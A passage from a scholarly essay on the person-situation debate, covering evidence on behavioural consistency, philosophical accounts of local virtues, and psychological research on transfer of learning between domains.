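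*The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, describes how personality psychologists argued for more than two decades about whether behaviour was too inconsistent for traits to exist. Walter Mischel started the argument in 1968 by calling the usual conception of traits "untenable". From 1979 onwards, Seymour Epstein developed one influential reply, that researchers had been comparing single acts when they should have been comparing averages.

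Suppose that what a person does on a given occasion depends partly on how honest she usually is and partly on things peculiar to that occasion, such as tiredness or a badly worded question. If single acts have a correlation of r with each other, a share r of the variation between people comes from their usual levels of honesty, and the remaining 1 − r comes from the occasion. Now add up k acts for each person. Her usual level counts k times, so its contribution to the variation is k²r. The peculiarities of different occasions partly cancel out, so their contribution is only k(1 − r). Usual levels therefore account for k²r out of a total of k²r + k(1 − r). Dividing both by k gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

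reliability of k acts = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reliability here is the expected correlation between one set of k acts and another set of the same size and kind. If r is 0.2, roughly the figure for Hartshorne and May's tests, and k is 10, the reliability is (10 × 0.2) / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71. So ten acts can give quite a good idea of how someone will behave on average over another ten, even though any one act is a poor guide to any other.

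This improves predictions about averages, but it helps much less with predicting the next act. On the same assumptions, a person's average over ten acts has a correlation of only about 0.38 with her eleventh. Even an endless record of her conduct would not raise the correlation above 0.45, the square root of 0.2, because the eleventh act still has its own peculiarities. If one pupil cheats at two opportunities in ten and another at four in ten, the second will almost certainly cheat more often over a hundred opportunities. On any single test, though, they will most likely behave alike, with both cheating or neither. Krahe observes in *Personality and Social Psychology* that predicting exactly what each of several people will do in a particular situation seems hopeless, although a person's behaviour in general is not entirely unpredictable.

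Predictions about a new setting are even less secure, because the formula assumes that future acts are of the same kind as past ones. Ten occasions on which the nurse admitted a mistake to a patient are good evidence about how she will treat her next ten patients. They are evidence about her tax return only if people who are more honest on the ward also tend to be more honest about tax, which no number of observations on the ward could establish.

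A person's average can also be stable when their character is very uneven. Suppose the nurse is always truthful with patients and never truthful with the tax office. If researchers recorded an equal number of acts from each setting, they would find her honest half the time, year after year, even though she lacks broad honesty. Averaging over many settings shows that some people are more honest overall than others, but not that any of them is reliably honest in each setting.

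### Recording everyday conduct

William Fleeson, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, had people carry small electronic devices for a few weeks as they went about their lives. Several times a day, they rated their current behaviour on scales from 1 to 7, for instance for how outgoing or conscientious they were being. Most people moved through nearly the whole range of each trait. Yet when Fleeson averaged separate halves of each person's ratings, the two averages agreed closely, with correlations near 0.9. In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, he concludes that the situationists were right about what people do from moment to moment, and their opponents about long-run trends.

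Fleeson's method covers far more situations than any laboratory study, so it is better suited to measuring breadth. But it was used to study traits like extraversion, which are not virtues, and it relied on participants rating themselves. Doris warns that self-reports of traits often have little or no correlation with measures of behaviour. The problem is presumably worse for moral traits, since few people like to report their own cruelty.

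Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015), in *Eavesdropping on Character*, recorded what people said instead of relying on self-reports. Their 186 participants wore a small device that recorded for 30 or 50 seconds every 9 to 18 minutes, over one or two weekends. Research assistants listened to the 19,063 recordings that contained speech and noted whenever the wearer did any of 14 things, such as apologising, offering help, thanking someone, bragging or blaming. People differed a great deal. On average they criticised others in 4.6 per cent of their recorded conversations, but one woman did so in 22.2 per cent of hers and ten people did so in none of theirs.

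The researchers could compare two weekends for 84 of the participants. Moral behaviour on the two weekends had an average correlation of 0.47 among 11 women recorded four weeks apart, and 0.52 among 73 adults recorded ten weeks apart. As a benchmark, the researchers measured how consistently the same people used prepositions, articles and other morally neutral kinds of word. Use of these words was no more stable, with average correlations of 0.26 and 0.45. Stability varied widely between moral behaviours. In the larger group, the correlation was 0.84 for apologising and 0.83 for offering help, but only 0.05 for expressing gratitude and 0.01 for bragging.

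This is good evidence that people have moral habits which last for weeks, and it is more persuasive because Doris, a leading critic of broad traits, helped to produce it. It is weaker evidence that these habits extend across situations, as Bollich and colleagues acknowledge, because they did not sort the recordings by situation. A man who apologised often on both weekends may have spent both with the same demanding relative. They suggest that future studies compare the same people at home, at work and with friends. Their method also misses silent acts such as cheating, and rare ones such as rescuing someone. Most of the participants were patients, patients' partners or people taking part in a meditation trial. Manson and Robbins (2017), in *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)*, examined other possible weaknesses, including the risks that people behave differently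 when they wear a recorder and that those who agree to wear one are unusual.

A more recent study, *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, shows why the choice of situations matters. The most common dilemmas concerned what people owe to those they have relationships with, and the kind of dilemma varied widely depending on whom people were with, but the classic experiments mostly tested how people treat strangers. Someone who lives alone also faces different tests of character from someone who looks after an ageing parent, so two people with equally broad traits might have quite different records of behaviour.

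Other recent laboratory studies have people make similar choices repeatedly. In *How often do you cheat?*, participants completed a series of tasks in which they could cheat. Those whose behaviour was stable either never cheated or cheated in every task. This is weak evidence for broad traits, because it follows almost automatically from what "stable" means. The strength of the evidence depends instead on how many participants were stable and how much the tasks differed. Scores on a questionnaire about honesty and humility did not distinguish the honest participants from the dishonest ones, although in other studies people with high scores have cheated less.

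People may also repeat a choice simply because they have made it before. In the experiment reported in *Unraveling the neural basis of repeated moral decisions*, participants chose repeatedly between two options while a screen showed the money at stake and how often they had picked each option. They tended to stick to their earlier choices, though they weighed consistency against the reward. Someone who tells the truth for the fifth time in an hour may partly want to match the first four, and that motive would be much weaker in a different place a month later.

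### Why none of these studies measures ranking of ends

In each of these designs, the researchers decide in advance which response counts as the good one and record how often people give it. To measure how well someone ranks her ends, they would also need to know what she thought was at stake, how much weight she gave each consideration, and whether those weights were right.

Darley and Batson's percentages for the seminarians count two different groups simply as students who did not help. They found that some of the hurried students did not see the man's condition as calling for a decision until they thought about it afterwards. Others arrived looking anxious, and had apparently felt torn between the man in the doorway and the experimenter who was waiting for them. Only the second group weighed the man's need against the experimenter's, and perhaps they did so badly. Darley and Batson also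 graded each response on a scale, which gave no points to students who failed to notice that the man might need help and one point to those who noticed but offered none. Higher marks depended on the amount of help, and the highest went to students who would not leave the man alone when he asked them to, although a person with good judgement would probably have scored lower.

In 1978, Batson and other colleagues came closer to measuring priorities. They told some students that the experimenter urgently needed their data and told others that it hardly mattered. Among the students who were in a hurry, most of those who thought the data was urgent walked past a man who seemed to need help, and most of the others stopped. So the students took account of how much the experimenter depended on them, as well as how little time they had. But the experiment could not show whether they gave that the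 right weight, which is a moral question that counting who stopped cannot answer.

Inconsistent honesty is also hard to interpret. Cantarero and Białek found in *Selective (dis)honesty* that observers accept and even reward inconsistent honesty in feedback when it suits the situation. For example, observers might approve of a teacher who overpraises a nervous beginner's first drawing but is frank with a professional. In Hartshorne and May's terms, the teacher is deceptive in one situation and honest in the other, which would count as evidence against a unified trait. But the teacher may have thought carefully about when kindness matters more than candour, or may merely dislike awkward conversations with beginners. Neither the observers' approval nor a recording of everything the teacher said would show which explanation is right.

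## The reply that virtues are local

In the late 1990s the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used the behavioural studies to argue that most people lack the broad traits that theories of virtue describe. Some defenders of virtue accept much of this argument but answer that people have virtues that are narrower than either side had assumed.

### From uneven conduct to local traits

According to Miller (2010), in *Character Traits, Social Psychology, and Impediments to Helping Behavior*, Harman sometimes rejects character traits altogether and sometimes seems to allow local ones. Doris is more explicit. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998), he starts from what we expect of a virtue. If we know that Jim is courageous, we expect him to do his duty on a sinking ship, even if nobody has ever seen him on one. More exactly, someone with a virtue will act on it with a probability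 well above chance in situations that call for it.

1. If most people had robust traits, such as a courage that holds up under pressure, each person's conduct would be consistent across many kinds of situation.
2. Systematic observation shows that it usually isn't.
3. Therefore most people probably lack such traits.

The second premise has less support than Doris suggests, since only the study of schoolchildren tests it directly. Doris answers the objection that our friends behave predictably by noting that most people go to the same workplace and come home to the same family, so their conduct may be regular because their circumstances are.

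In *Lack of Character* (2002), Doris proposes that people have local traits instead, such as "courage in the courtroom" or "honesty in taking tests". A personality is then a collection of local traits, some good and some bad. We could predict a lot of what a man will do from a complete list of his local traits, but we could not tell from it whether he is honest, because he would probably have some honest dispositions and some dishonest ones.

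Doris thinks local traits can be extremely narrow. In his 1998 example, a caller reliably helps a stranger pick up papers after finding a dime in the phone booth, and reliably doesn't help after finding none. The example is a poor one because the dime finding has held up badly. The schoolchildren's results are better evidence, but low correlations between different tests would also appear if children had no stable traits at all. Evidence for local traits has to show that behavior is stable within one kind of situation as well as inconsistent between kinds.

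The dispute has since become less sharp. Haldane (2026) describes a general retreat from attacking the idea of character to studying how character and circumstances interact, and cites Doris's recent restatement of his own position as an example.

### Virtues that people learn one setting at a time

Doris offered local traits as an alternative to virtues, but a skill theorist can say that virtues normally take the form of local traits. In *The Skillfulness of Virtue* (2018), Stichter claims an advantage for his view because psychologists who doubt global traits do not doubt that people acquire skills. If people learn virtues as they learn skills, in one setting at a time, we should expect their conduct to be uneven. Suppose a woman has spent years in a laboratory where everyone discusses their mistakes openly, but grew up in a family where nobody did. She may be frank about her mistakes at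 work but evasive about those she makes at home, just as a pianist may play well alone but badly in an ensemble.

The explanation is plausible, but almost any theory that denies global traits also predicts uneven conduct. The skill theorist should predict, more specifically, that people behave best in the kinds of situation where they have practised and received good feedback. The classic studies could not test this because they did not record their participants' moral experience.

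Robert Adams's account in *A Theory of Virtue* (2006) has the same structure. He holds that virtues consist of modules, or "micro-virtues", for different kinds of situation. For example, physical courage and moral courage are separate modules. People learn modules in particular domains and may later join them into something broader. A boy might learn to admit to his parents that he broke a plate, and separately learn not to copy at school, long before he connects the two.

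Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, explains why he expects the modules to be separate. A soldier's bravery means accepting a danger he could run away from, while a cancer patient's means coping with pain and danger she cannot escape. A person may be able to do one and not the other. Similarly, lying, stealing and cheating in a test are wrong for rather different reasons, so a child may need different perceptions, motives and habits to avoid each. Adams thinks this plausibly explains the low correlations among the schoolchildren's tests.

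Adams, who is not a skill theorist, doubts that honesty is as unified as the skill of playing the piano in different styles and venues. The scope objection assumes that virtues apply more widely than skills, but if Adams is right, some virtues are less unified than some skills.

His account leaves open how people join the modules. If the boy only acquires more of them, he will be honest in more situations but have nothing to guide him in a new one. If he joins them by understanding what owing someone the truth involves, he can apply that understanding to new cases. But then he has begun to acquire the general judgement that the local reply was meant to make unnecessary.

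### Upton, Badhwar and Snow

Candace Upton also defends local traits, which she calls situational traits, but her reasons do not depend on experiments. Her examples include close-friend-honesty and good-mood-compassion. She objects that Doris's local traits are only dispositions to behave in certain ways, whereas hers are traits of character. An example from Sosa's *Situations Against Virtues* (2012) shows the difference. Tom gives up his seat on the bus to a frail old person. He may be concerned for that person, or he may want to impress his girlfriend. If he always gives up his seat when she is with him, he has a stable disposition, but we don't yet know whether that disposition is kind.

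Once we count motives as part of a trait, uneven conduct is weaker evidence that traits are local. *Character, global and local* argues that the experiments support local traits only if a trait is a link between stimulus and response. If traits are inclinations, one broad inclination can produce different behaviour depending on which other inclinations compete with it. A seminarian who hurried past the man in the doorway may have had the same wish to help as one who stopped, but also a strong wish not to let the experimenter down. Upton can accept this and still say that some people are honest with close friends but have no inclination to be honest with anyone else. Her view lets us describe such people, but psychologists would have to find out how many there are.

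In "The Limited Unity of Virtue" (1996), Neera Badhwar argues that the virtues are united within a domain of life but not across domains. A teacher who is kind to her pupils but unfair, for example, will often get kindness wrong, because she comforts her favourites and overlooks the child who most needs comforting. To be fully kind in the classroom, she needs to be fair there too. But she could have both virtues with her pupils and neither with her brothers, with whom she has quarrelled for years over their parents' house.

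Badhwar's thesis keeps the more convincing part of Aristotle's argument, that one fault distorts judgement about connected matters, and drops the implausible claim that it ruins judgement everywhere. But it is hard to say where a domain ends. Greed can affect a teacher's decisions about both private tuition and the house. The thesis implies that she has two separate failings if domains are divided by role, but only one if they are divided by what is at stake.

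Nancy Snow also uses psychology to defend virtue, but she wants to show that virtues can be broad. She relies on cognitive-affective personality theory, which Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda set out in 1995. According to the theory, a personality is a network of beliefs, feelings, expectations and goals. A situation activates some of these, which activate others, and the links grow stronger with use. A person's actions therefore depend on what the situation means to her. A man might, for example, snap at his manager's question, his wife's suggestion and his son's correction, but cheerfully take loud abuse from football fans. He snaps whenever he feels that someone he respects has judged him inadequate, but an observer who classified situations by how hostile they were would think him inconsistent.

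If virtues work like this, a trait that looks local to an observer may be quite broad from the agent's point of view. This is a useful correction to studies in which only the researchers decide which situations are alike. The theory also suggests how people could broaden their virtues. The man, for example, could learn to notice when he is about to take a question as criticism, and practise answering it as a question.

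But consistency of this kind is not enough for virtue. A landlord might be fair whenever he thinks fairness is at issue, but never think it is at issue with his tenants. His conduct fits what situations mean to him, but he misjudges the ones involving tenants. To call his trait a virtue, we would also need to know that he sees situations correctly.

### Good drivers in bad weather

Ernest Sosa defends virtue theory by comparing moral competence to competence at driving. Doris and Amaya (2018) explain in *Epistemic Situationism* that bad weather and heavy traffic can upset a driver's performance, and that people tend to overrate their own driving. Nobody concludes from this that there are no good drivers. Sosa holds that virtue theory likewise needs "correction, not rejection". He thinks we should accept that practical wisdom is less robust than we had hoped, without calling it an illusion.

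Stichter also compares virtue to driving. Most adults become competent drivers but very few become experts, and traffic laws require only competence. We might similarly expect everyone to be morally competent and regard full virtue as a form of expertise. Expertise usually takes about ten years of deliberate practice, in which people keep attempting things they cannot yet do, so full virtue is likely to be rare. On this view, an experiment in which most people behave badly gives us little evidence about whether virtue exists.

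Skill theorists can therefore answer the situationists by saying either that virtue is common but local or that it is broad but rare. Micah Lott, in "Situationism, Skill, and the Rarity of Virtue" (2014), examines the claim that psychological research justifies believing that very few people have Aristotelian virtues, and asks why this should be a problem for virtue ethics. The comparison with skill makes rarity less of a problem, since few people play the violin superbly, and that is no reason to doubt that some people can or to stop teaching it. But the rarity reply does not explain how everyone else behaves. It also does not answer the scope objection, because it leaves virtue as broad as the objection says it is.

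In *A theory of virtue*, a short introduction to his book, Adams (2010) rejects the rarity reply. He thinks real virtues exist in a wide variety of actual lives, and that a realistic account of them matters if we want to foster good qualities in ourselves and others. Someone who combined the two replies would have to say that ordinary people have local virtues to some degree and that a few experts have something broader. That is probably the most believable position, but anyone who holds it concedes that people have meant more by virtue than local virtue.

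Doris and Amaya doubt that Sosa's reply achieves much. Most situationists could agree with him about drivers. The notion of a safe driver is still useful, for example to insurers, even though people overrate their driving. But virtue is also something to aspire to, and it may not inspire anyone if it fails whenever conditions are slightly unfavourable. Doris and Amaya also ask how much credit people deserve for forming true beliefs if their success depends on circumstances they never sought and don't know they need. The same question arises about an accountant who has only worked for honest firms and may have no idea how he would behave in a dishonest one.

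### Miller's objection

Christian Miller has a different explanation of why people help on some occasions and not others. He thinks many people have a broad disposition to help that stays inactive until something such as guilt, embarrassment or a good mood triggers it. Someone who has just embarrassed himself may offer to carry a stranger's bags because he wants to feel better and believes helping will do that. Once he feels better, he stops helping. In a 1997 study by Robert Baron, 45 to 61 per cent of people in shopping malls helped just after passing shops that smelled of cookies or cinnamon rolls, compared with 12.5 to 25 per cent near places such as clothes shops.

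On Miller's view, this disposition is global but is not a virtue. A compassionate person would pick up dropped papers whatever her mood, and for the other person's sake. Miller (2016), in *Virtue Cultivation in Light of Situationism*, assumes that many people have unconscious dispositions of this sort, and that people who have them don't count as virtuous at that moment. If so, the local reply explains uneven helping wrongly, because people who help near a bakery have not learned a kindness specific to that setting.

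The objection also challenges the driving analogy. A competent driver knows that ice is dangerous and slows down. If his braking depended, without his knowing it, on whether he had just smelled cinnamon, we would hesitate to call him competent even in good weather. Upton's good-mood-compassion faces the same difficulty. Doris and Amaya argue similarly that being a trustworthy source of knowledge might reasonably be limited to one domain or community, but should not depend heavily on a person's mood.

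The seriousness of the objection depends partly on how strong such influences are. Baron's study compared different shoppers, so it does not show that any one person's kindness changes with the smell, and findings about good moods have a mixed record. Skill theorists can also point out that drivers changed their habits once they learned how much tiredness and alcohol affected them. Some influences on helping may be open to training as well. In an experiment by Miho Toi and Daniel Batson, which Miller describes, students heard an interview with a fictional classmate who had broken both legs. Of those asked to listen objectively, 33 per cent agreed to help her catch up with lectures, compared with 71 per cent of those asked to imagine her point of view. People can practise imagining someone's point of view. Still, they can correct only for influences they know about, and Miller argues that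 people are often unaware of such influences.

### How local can a virtue be?

Doris gives the example of a man who is courageous only when sailing in rough weather with friends. Calling this a virtue seems to make virtue too easy, since almost anyone could find some situation in which they behave well. Alfano (2013) argues in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics* that most replies to situationism either fail or give up something virtue ethics needs. Defenders of local virtue give up consistency across situations, so they need to explain what keeps virtues from becoming too narrow to count as virtues.

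Doris's theory provides no basis for deciding how narrowly to describe a local virtue. A reviewer of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews imagines Henry, who is honest at work but not at home or with friends. We could say that Henry has workplace honesty, or we could divide that trait further into honesty about financial disclosures and honesty where his ambitions are at stake.

If virtues are like skills, some traits are too narrow to be virtues, because a skill has to achieve a fairly general outcome. Someone who could handle a boat only with his friends aboard would not have learned to sail, and courage that he showed only when sailing with them seems too narrow for the same reason. Courage at sea would be general enough.

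Adams's account suggests a better answer, because it explains why courage should not be divided according to whether friends are present. He defines virtue as persisting excellence in being for the good, and he separates modules of virtue where the reasons or the difficulties differ. Facing a danger one could escape is a different task from enduring one that is inescapable, so these may well require two kinds of courage. But a storm is just as dangerous, and the crew just as worth saving, whether the crew are friends or strangers.

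The sailor might reply that he is brave for his friends' sake. This is a good reason, but it also applies on land. If he cares about his friends' safety, we would expect him to take risks for them in a house fire too, unless fire frightens him in a way that water doesn't. If he wouldn't even feel that he ought to, we should suspect that something else makes him brave at sea, such as a wish to look good at the helm. A local virtue can therefore show itself in a fairly narrow range of situations, but the concern behind it has to extend to every case where the same reasons apply, even if fear or inexperience sometimes stops the person from acting on it.

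This standard is stricter than the one Doris uses for local traits. Stable behaviour in a courtroom is enough for "courage in the courtroom" but not for a virtue.

### Is the nurse honest?

The nurse tells patients about her mistakes and lies on her tax return. She may be honest with people who depend on her, or honest except where money is at stake. Both descriptions fit what we know, but they lead to different predictions. Suppose the hospital offers each nurse on the ward a bonus for reporting no errors this month. If the first description is right, she will report her mistakes as usual. If the second is right, she will be tempted to hide them, because her candour on the ward has so far depended mainly on having no financial reason to give it up.

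Suppose she reports her mistakes and loses the bonus. A critic might still say that her tax return shows she never valued honesty as such. That may be true, but she could still have a virtue. Adams thinks virtuous people should care about more than their own virtue, including how other people's lives go. A nurse who tells a patient the truth because he needs it to decide about his treatment has an admirable motive, even if she never thinks about honesty. Her reason has little to do with tax, where cheating is wrong mainly because it is unfair to the people who pay.

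Still, in both cases she makes a statement to someone who is entitled to the truth and relies on her to give it. If that is why she tells patients the truth, the same reason applies to the tax office, and she is ignoring it there. If her reason is the welfare of people in her care, it applies to a former patient who telephones a year later to ask whether her mistake caused his limp, but perhaps not to the tax office. If she tells him the truth, though he is no longer on her ward and she could easily avoid the question, it is fair to say that she has a real virtue. "Candour towards patients" would be a better name for it than "honesty", which would lead people to trust her where they shouldn't.

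### Conflicts between domains

If people can have real virtues this local, the scope objection fails on breadth, because virtues and skills would both belong to limited parts of life. But the objection also concerned how to choose between the goals of different domains, and local virtues do not help with that. Badhwar's teacher can weigh kindness against fairness among her pupils, but what she has learned in the classroom does not help her decide whether to miss her brother's wedding for their examination.

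Woodcock (2021), in *Thinking the Right Way (at the Right Time) about Virtues and Skills*, gives the example of a soldier who must choose between fighting alongside his comrades and refusing to fight, in protest against regulations that disrespect gay and transgender people. Either choice may take courage, and to decide between them he has to compare loyalty with justice. Local courage does not equip him to make that comparison, and Stichter, who shares Jacobson's worry about feedback, does not think a general skill of living could either.

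Another of Woodcock's cases suggests that it can be good to keep parts of life separate. A stranger who urgently needs food or medicine seems to have a stronger claim on someone's time and money than a friend she could take to lunch. But a person who always acted on that comparison would eventually have no friends. Woodcock suggests that people might do better if they sometimes kept such general reasons out of mind. This gives the defender of local virtue a reason not to weigh friendship against charity every time. But a person still has to decide how much of her life to protect in this way, which requires comparing friendship with charity at least once.

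The reply also does not address the unity of a life. Doris allows that a person's mixture of good and bad local traits may suit the life she has chosen or fallen into. The police officer who commits crimes at weekends could have every local virtue that police work calls for, including the right concern for the people he protects on duty. A defender of local virtue can list his virtues and vices accurately, but she needs a principle that is not local to either setting to say that he ought to judge his weekends by the standards he applies on patrol.

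## Experiments on transfer of skill between domains

Whether people learn virtues one setting at a time depends partly on how much of what they learn in one setting carries over to another. Psychologists call this transfer and have studied it for more than a century, mostly in non-moral skills such as chess, arithmetic and puzzle-solving. Transfer is near when the new task closely resembles the practised one, and far when it doesn't.

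### Identical elements

In the nineteenth century, teachers often defended Latin and geometry by saying that they trained attention, memory and reasoning in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested this idea on much smaller tasks. In one experiment, five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both e and s. Before and after the practice, they also marked words containing other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and capital As among other letters. They kept some of their new speed on these tasks but little of their new accuracy. Accuracy improved most when the new pair of letters included e or s and the page looked like the practice pages.

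One participant practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes, which cut the time for a set of pages by 30 per cent and halved the errors. On tests with other parts of speech, the same person was hardly any faster than before the practice, and errors rose from 15 to 50.

In an earlier experiment in the series, people practised judging the areas of rectangles and learned the true area after each guess. They improved with rectangles, but less with other shapes. When practice did help with another shape, the reason was usually obvious. For example, someone might compare a triangle with a rectangle she remembered, or allow for her tendency to guess too low. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves another only as far as the two share components. This conclusion became the theory of identical elements.

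Thorndike and Woodworth called their own experiments rough, and many of them had a single participant. A bigger problem is that their theory of identical elements has no clear definition of an element. In 1908 Charles Judd reported an experiment in which boys threw darts at a target under water. He had taught one group how water bends light. Both groups did equally well when the target was twelve inches down, but when he raised it to four inches, the boys who understood refraction did much better. Judd thought they had transferred a general principle. Thorndike could reply that the principle was itself an element common to both depths. But if any useful idea can count as an element, the theory can explain every case of transfer after the event, and it can predict transfer only when researchers specify in advance what two tasks share.

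### Different kinds of distance

Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argue in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) that psychologists had studied far transfer for a century without settling whether it occurs, because they had been comparing very different things. They classify studies along nine dimensions. Three concern what people transfer: whether they learned a fixed procedure or a general principle; whether the learning makes them faster, makes them more accurate, or changes how they approach a problem; and whether someone tells them to use what they learned or they must realise for themselves that it is relevant.

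The other six dimensions concern the context. Suppose a girl learns about percentages at school and passes a written test on them. Ten years later, she and her husband are in a bank, working out aloud whether they can afford a loan. The knowledge domain has changed from mathematics to household finance, the place has changed from a classroom to a bank, and ten years have passed. Her purpose is no longer to pass a test. The social setting has changed because she is working with someone else, and the format has changed from writing to speech. If she gets the sum wrong, any of these changes might be the cause.

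Barnett and Ceci find substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but conclude that researchers have not tested many of the conditions that matter most. They also think it is a mistake to calculate a single average effect for all far transfer.

### The fortress and the tumour

In 1980 Gick and Holyoak published a set of experiments based on a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

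Before attempting the puzzle, some students read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but its ruler has planted mines that only a large force would set off, so the general divides his army and sends small groups down all the roads at once. When the students could look back at the story and knew it might contain a hint, 76 per cent of them found the solution with converging rays, compared with 8 per cent of students who had read no story. In another version, the general divides his army the same way, but only to put on an impressive parade, and 49 per cent of the students who read it solved the puzzle.

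Gick and Holyoak then removed the hint for some students. All of them memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones for what seemed to be a memory test, then tried the tumour puzzle. Eleven of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help solved it, but only three of the 15 who were not told did, and probably only one of those three had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so most of the second group knew the story they needed but did not think to use it. These groups were small, and students did better in another experiment when they had memorised only the fortress story. Of those 17 students, 41 per cent solved the puzzle without a hint and another 35 per cent after getting one.

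In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the hint changes only how much people have to remember and recognise for themselves. Its effect suggests that people often fail to transfer what they know because nothing reminds them of it.

People can also transfer a bad idea. Gick and Holyoak asked some students to make their own plan for the general. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 10 later suggested spreading the rays out over time, which would damage the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. Only three of the other 21 students suggested this.

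Later experiments show that transfer depends heavily on how closely two problems resemble each other. In 1986 Rand Spencer and Robert Weisberg found no transfer from such stories to the tumour puzzle when the puzzle came six minutes later in a different context. But Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, found a great deal of transfer after three to seven days. Their students had learned about the tumour puzzle from a psychology textbook, and in the laboratory were asked how to repair the filament of a sealed light bulb with a laser that would shatter the glass at full strength. Nobody mentioned the textbook, yet 81 per cent of the 21 students suggested using several weak lasers, compared with one of ten students whose textbook did not discuss the tumour. Three of the four students in the first group who failed could not solve the tumour puzzle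 either, so they had probably never learned the solution.

Lasers are much more like X-rays than armies are, which is probably why the students made the connection. They used what they had learned in a new place, for a new purpose and several days later, but the subject was fairly similar. Whether this counts as far transfer depends on which of Barnett and Ceci's dimensions one uses.

Even within one subject, students often fail to apply what they have learned. Ignoring air resistance, gravity is the only force on a coin in mid-air after someone throws it straight up, but most people believe that the force of the throw is still acting. John Clement reported in 1982 that 12 per cent of students got this right at the beginning of a university mechanics course and 28 per cent got it right at the end.

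### Chess memory and brain training

Chess masters can glance at a board and remember where most of the pieces were. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested whether masters simply have better memories. A master, a strong amateur and a beginner each looked at a position for five seconds and then tried to set it up on another board. With positions of about 25 pieces from the middle of real games, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. They proposed that a master sees familiar groups of pieces, which they call chunks, where a beginner sees separate pieces, and that a random board contains few such groups.

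The study had only three participants, and the claim that the master's advantage disappears on random boards was too strong. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) covers 55 experiments from chess, music, programming, sport and other fields. Experts remembered random material better than novices did in 49 of them. The correlation between expertise and memory for random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished results. Shuffled pieces still form a few familiar patterns by chance, and experts are more likely to spot them. This finding fits Chase and Simon's theory of chunks rather well, and gives no reason to think chess improves memory for things other than chess.

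Psychologists have also tried to produce far transfer deliberately. Many of their programmes train working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly and do something with it, in the hope of improving reasoning or school marks. Others teach children chess or music for the same reason. In 2019, *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, combined the results of earlier meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. Working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, but its effects on abilities such as reasoning and language were small at best, as were those of chess, music and video games. These small effects fell to zero once the researchers allowed for journals' preference for positive results and counted only studies whose control group had also done an engaging activity.

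Many of the early successes were probably flukes. A typical study had about 20 people in each group, but Sala and colleagues calculate that about 175 are needed to reliably detect an effect of a realistic size. Their explanation for people who excel in several fields is that those with high general ability learn most things quickly, so they may be good at both chess and mathematics without either skill having helped the other.

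Near transfer also follows the pattern Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected. According to *Working memory training in typically developing children*, which covers 41 studies and 2,375 children, training improved children's scores more on memory tests that resembled it more closely. Intelligence and school achievement hardly changed.

Critics dispute the result for music. In *Near and far transfer*, Bigand and Tillmann (2022) reanalysed data from Sala and Gobet (2020) and found a significant benefit from musical training. They argue that Sala and Gobet failed to separate near from far transfer, and left out near-transfer results for the music groups but kept them for the active control groups. They also point out that meta-analysts make many such decisions when they already know the results. The warning is fair, but the dispute is partly about which effects count as near. If music lessons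 help a child tell similar speech sounds apart, one researcher might call that far transfer, while another might call it near because both tasks require careful listening.

Researchers disagree more deeply about whether to average these studies at all. Barnett and Ceci would expect an average to hide conditions under which far transfer succeeds. Gobet and Sala reply in *Cognitive Training* that there is little or no real variation between types of training, which suggests that the average hides no successful programmes. That is a good answer for these programmes, but most of them exercise a mental capacity and do not teach a principle that people could apply elsewhere, so they provide little evidence about cases like Judd's.

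The most recent reviews have not changed the overall findings much. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* (2025) reports limited benefits from computerised brain training for healthy older people. *The effectiveness of serious games for training of attention and executive functions* (2026), a review of nine studies of educational games, finds consistent improvement in the abilities the games trained, but mixed evidence of any benefit in schoolwork or daily life. For older people with mild cognitive impairment, *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults* (2026) gives an average far-transfer effect of 0.23 standard deviations across eight trials, with an uncertainty range of −0.35 to 0.81. One trial with a very large effect accounts for much of that average. Near transfer had disappeared in the four trials that tested it at least 12 weeks after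 training.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, compared training on span tasks, in which people recall a list after a short delay, with training on updating tasks, in which they keep track of a list that keeps changing. Across 55 studies with 3,492 participants, transfer between the two was stronger in one direction than in the other. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements does not obviously predict this, because if transfer depended only on what two tasks have in common, it should be equally strong both ways. A defender of the theory could answer that one task may contain nearly everything the other requires and more, but this adds an assumption. Effects on abilities other than working memory were again small, at 0.12 standard deviations for updating training and 0.01 for span training.

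The median training time in Fu and colleagues' analysis was only seven hours. Nobody becomes an expert in that time, so studies like these don't show what years of practice might do. Studies of experts are more informative about that.

### When expertise fails or gets in the way

Radiologists search images for small abnormalities for a living. In a 1998 study by Calvin Nodine and Elizabeth Krupinski, they did no better than other people at searching ordinary pictures, including crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* children's books. Surgeons' experience can be just as specific. In a 2007 study by Kent Van Sickle and colleagues, neither years in practice nor the number of keyhole operations performed predicted surgeons' scores on a simulator of keyhole surgery, but previous use of the simulator did.

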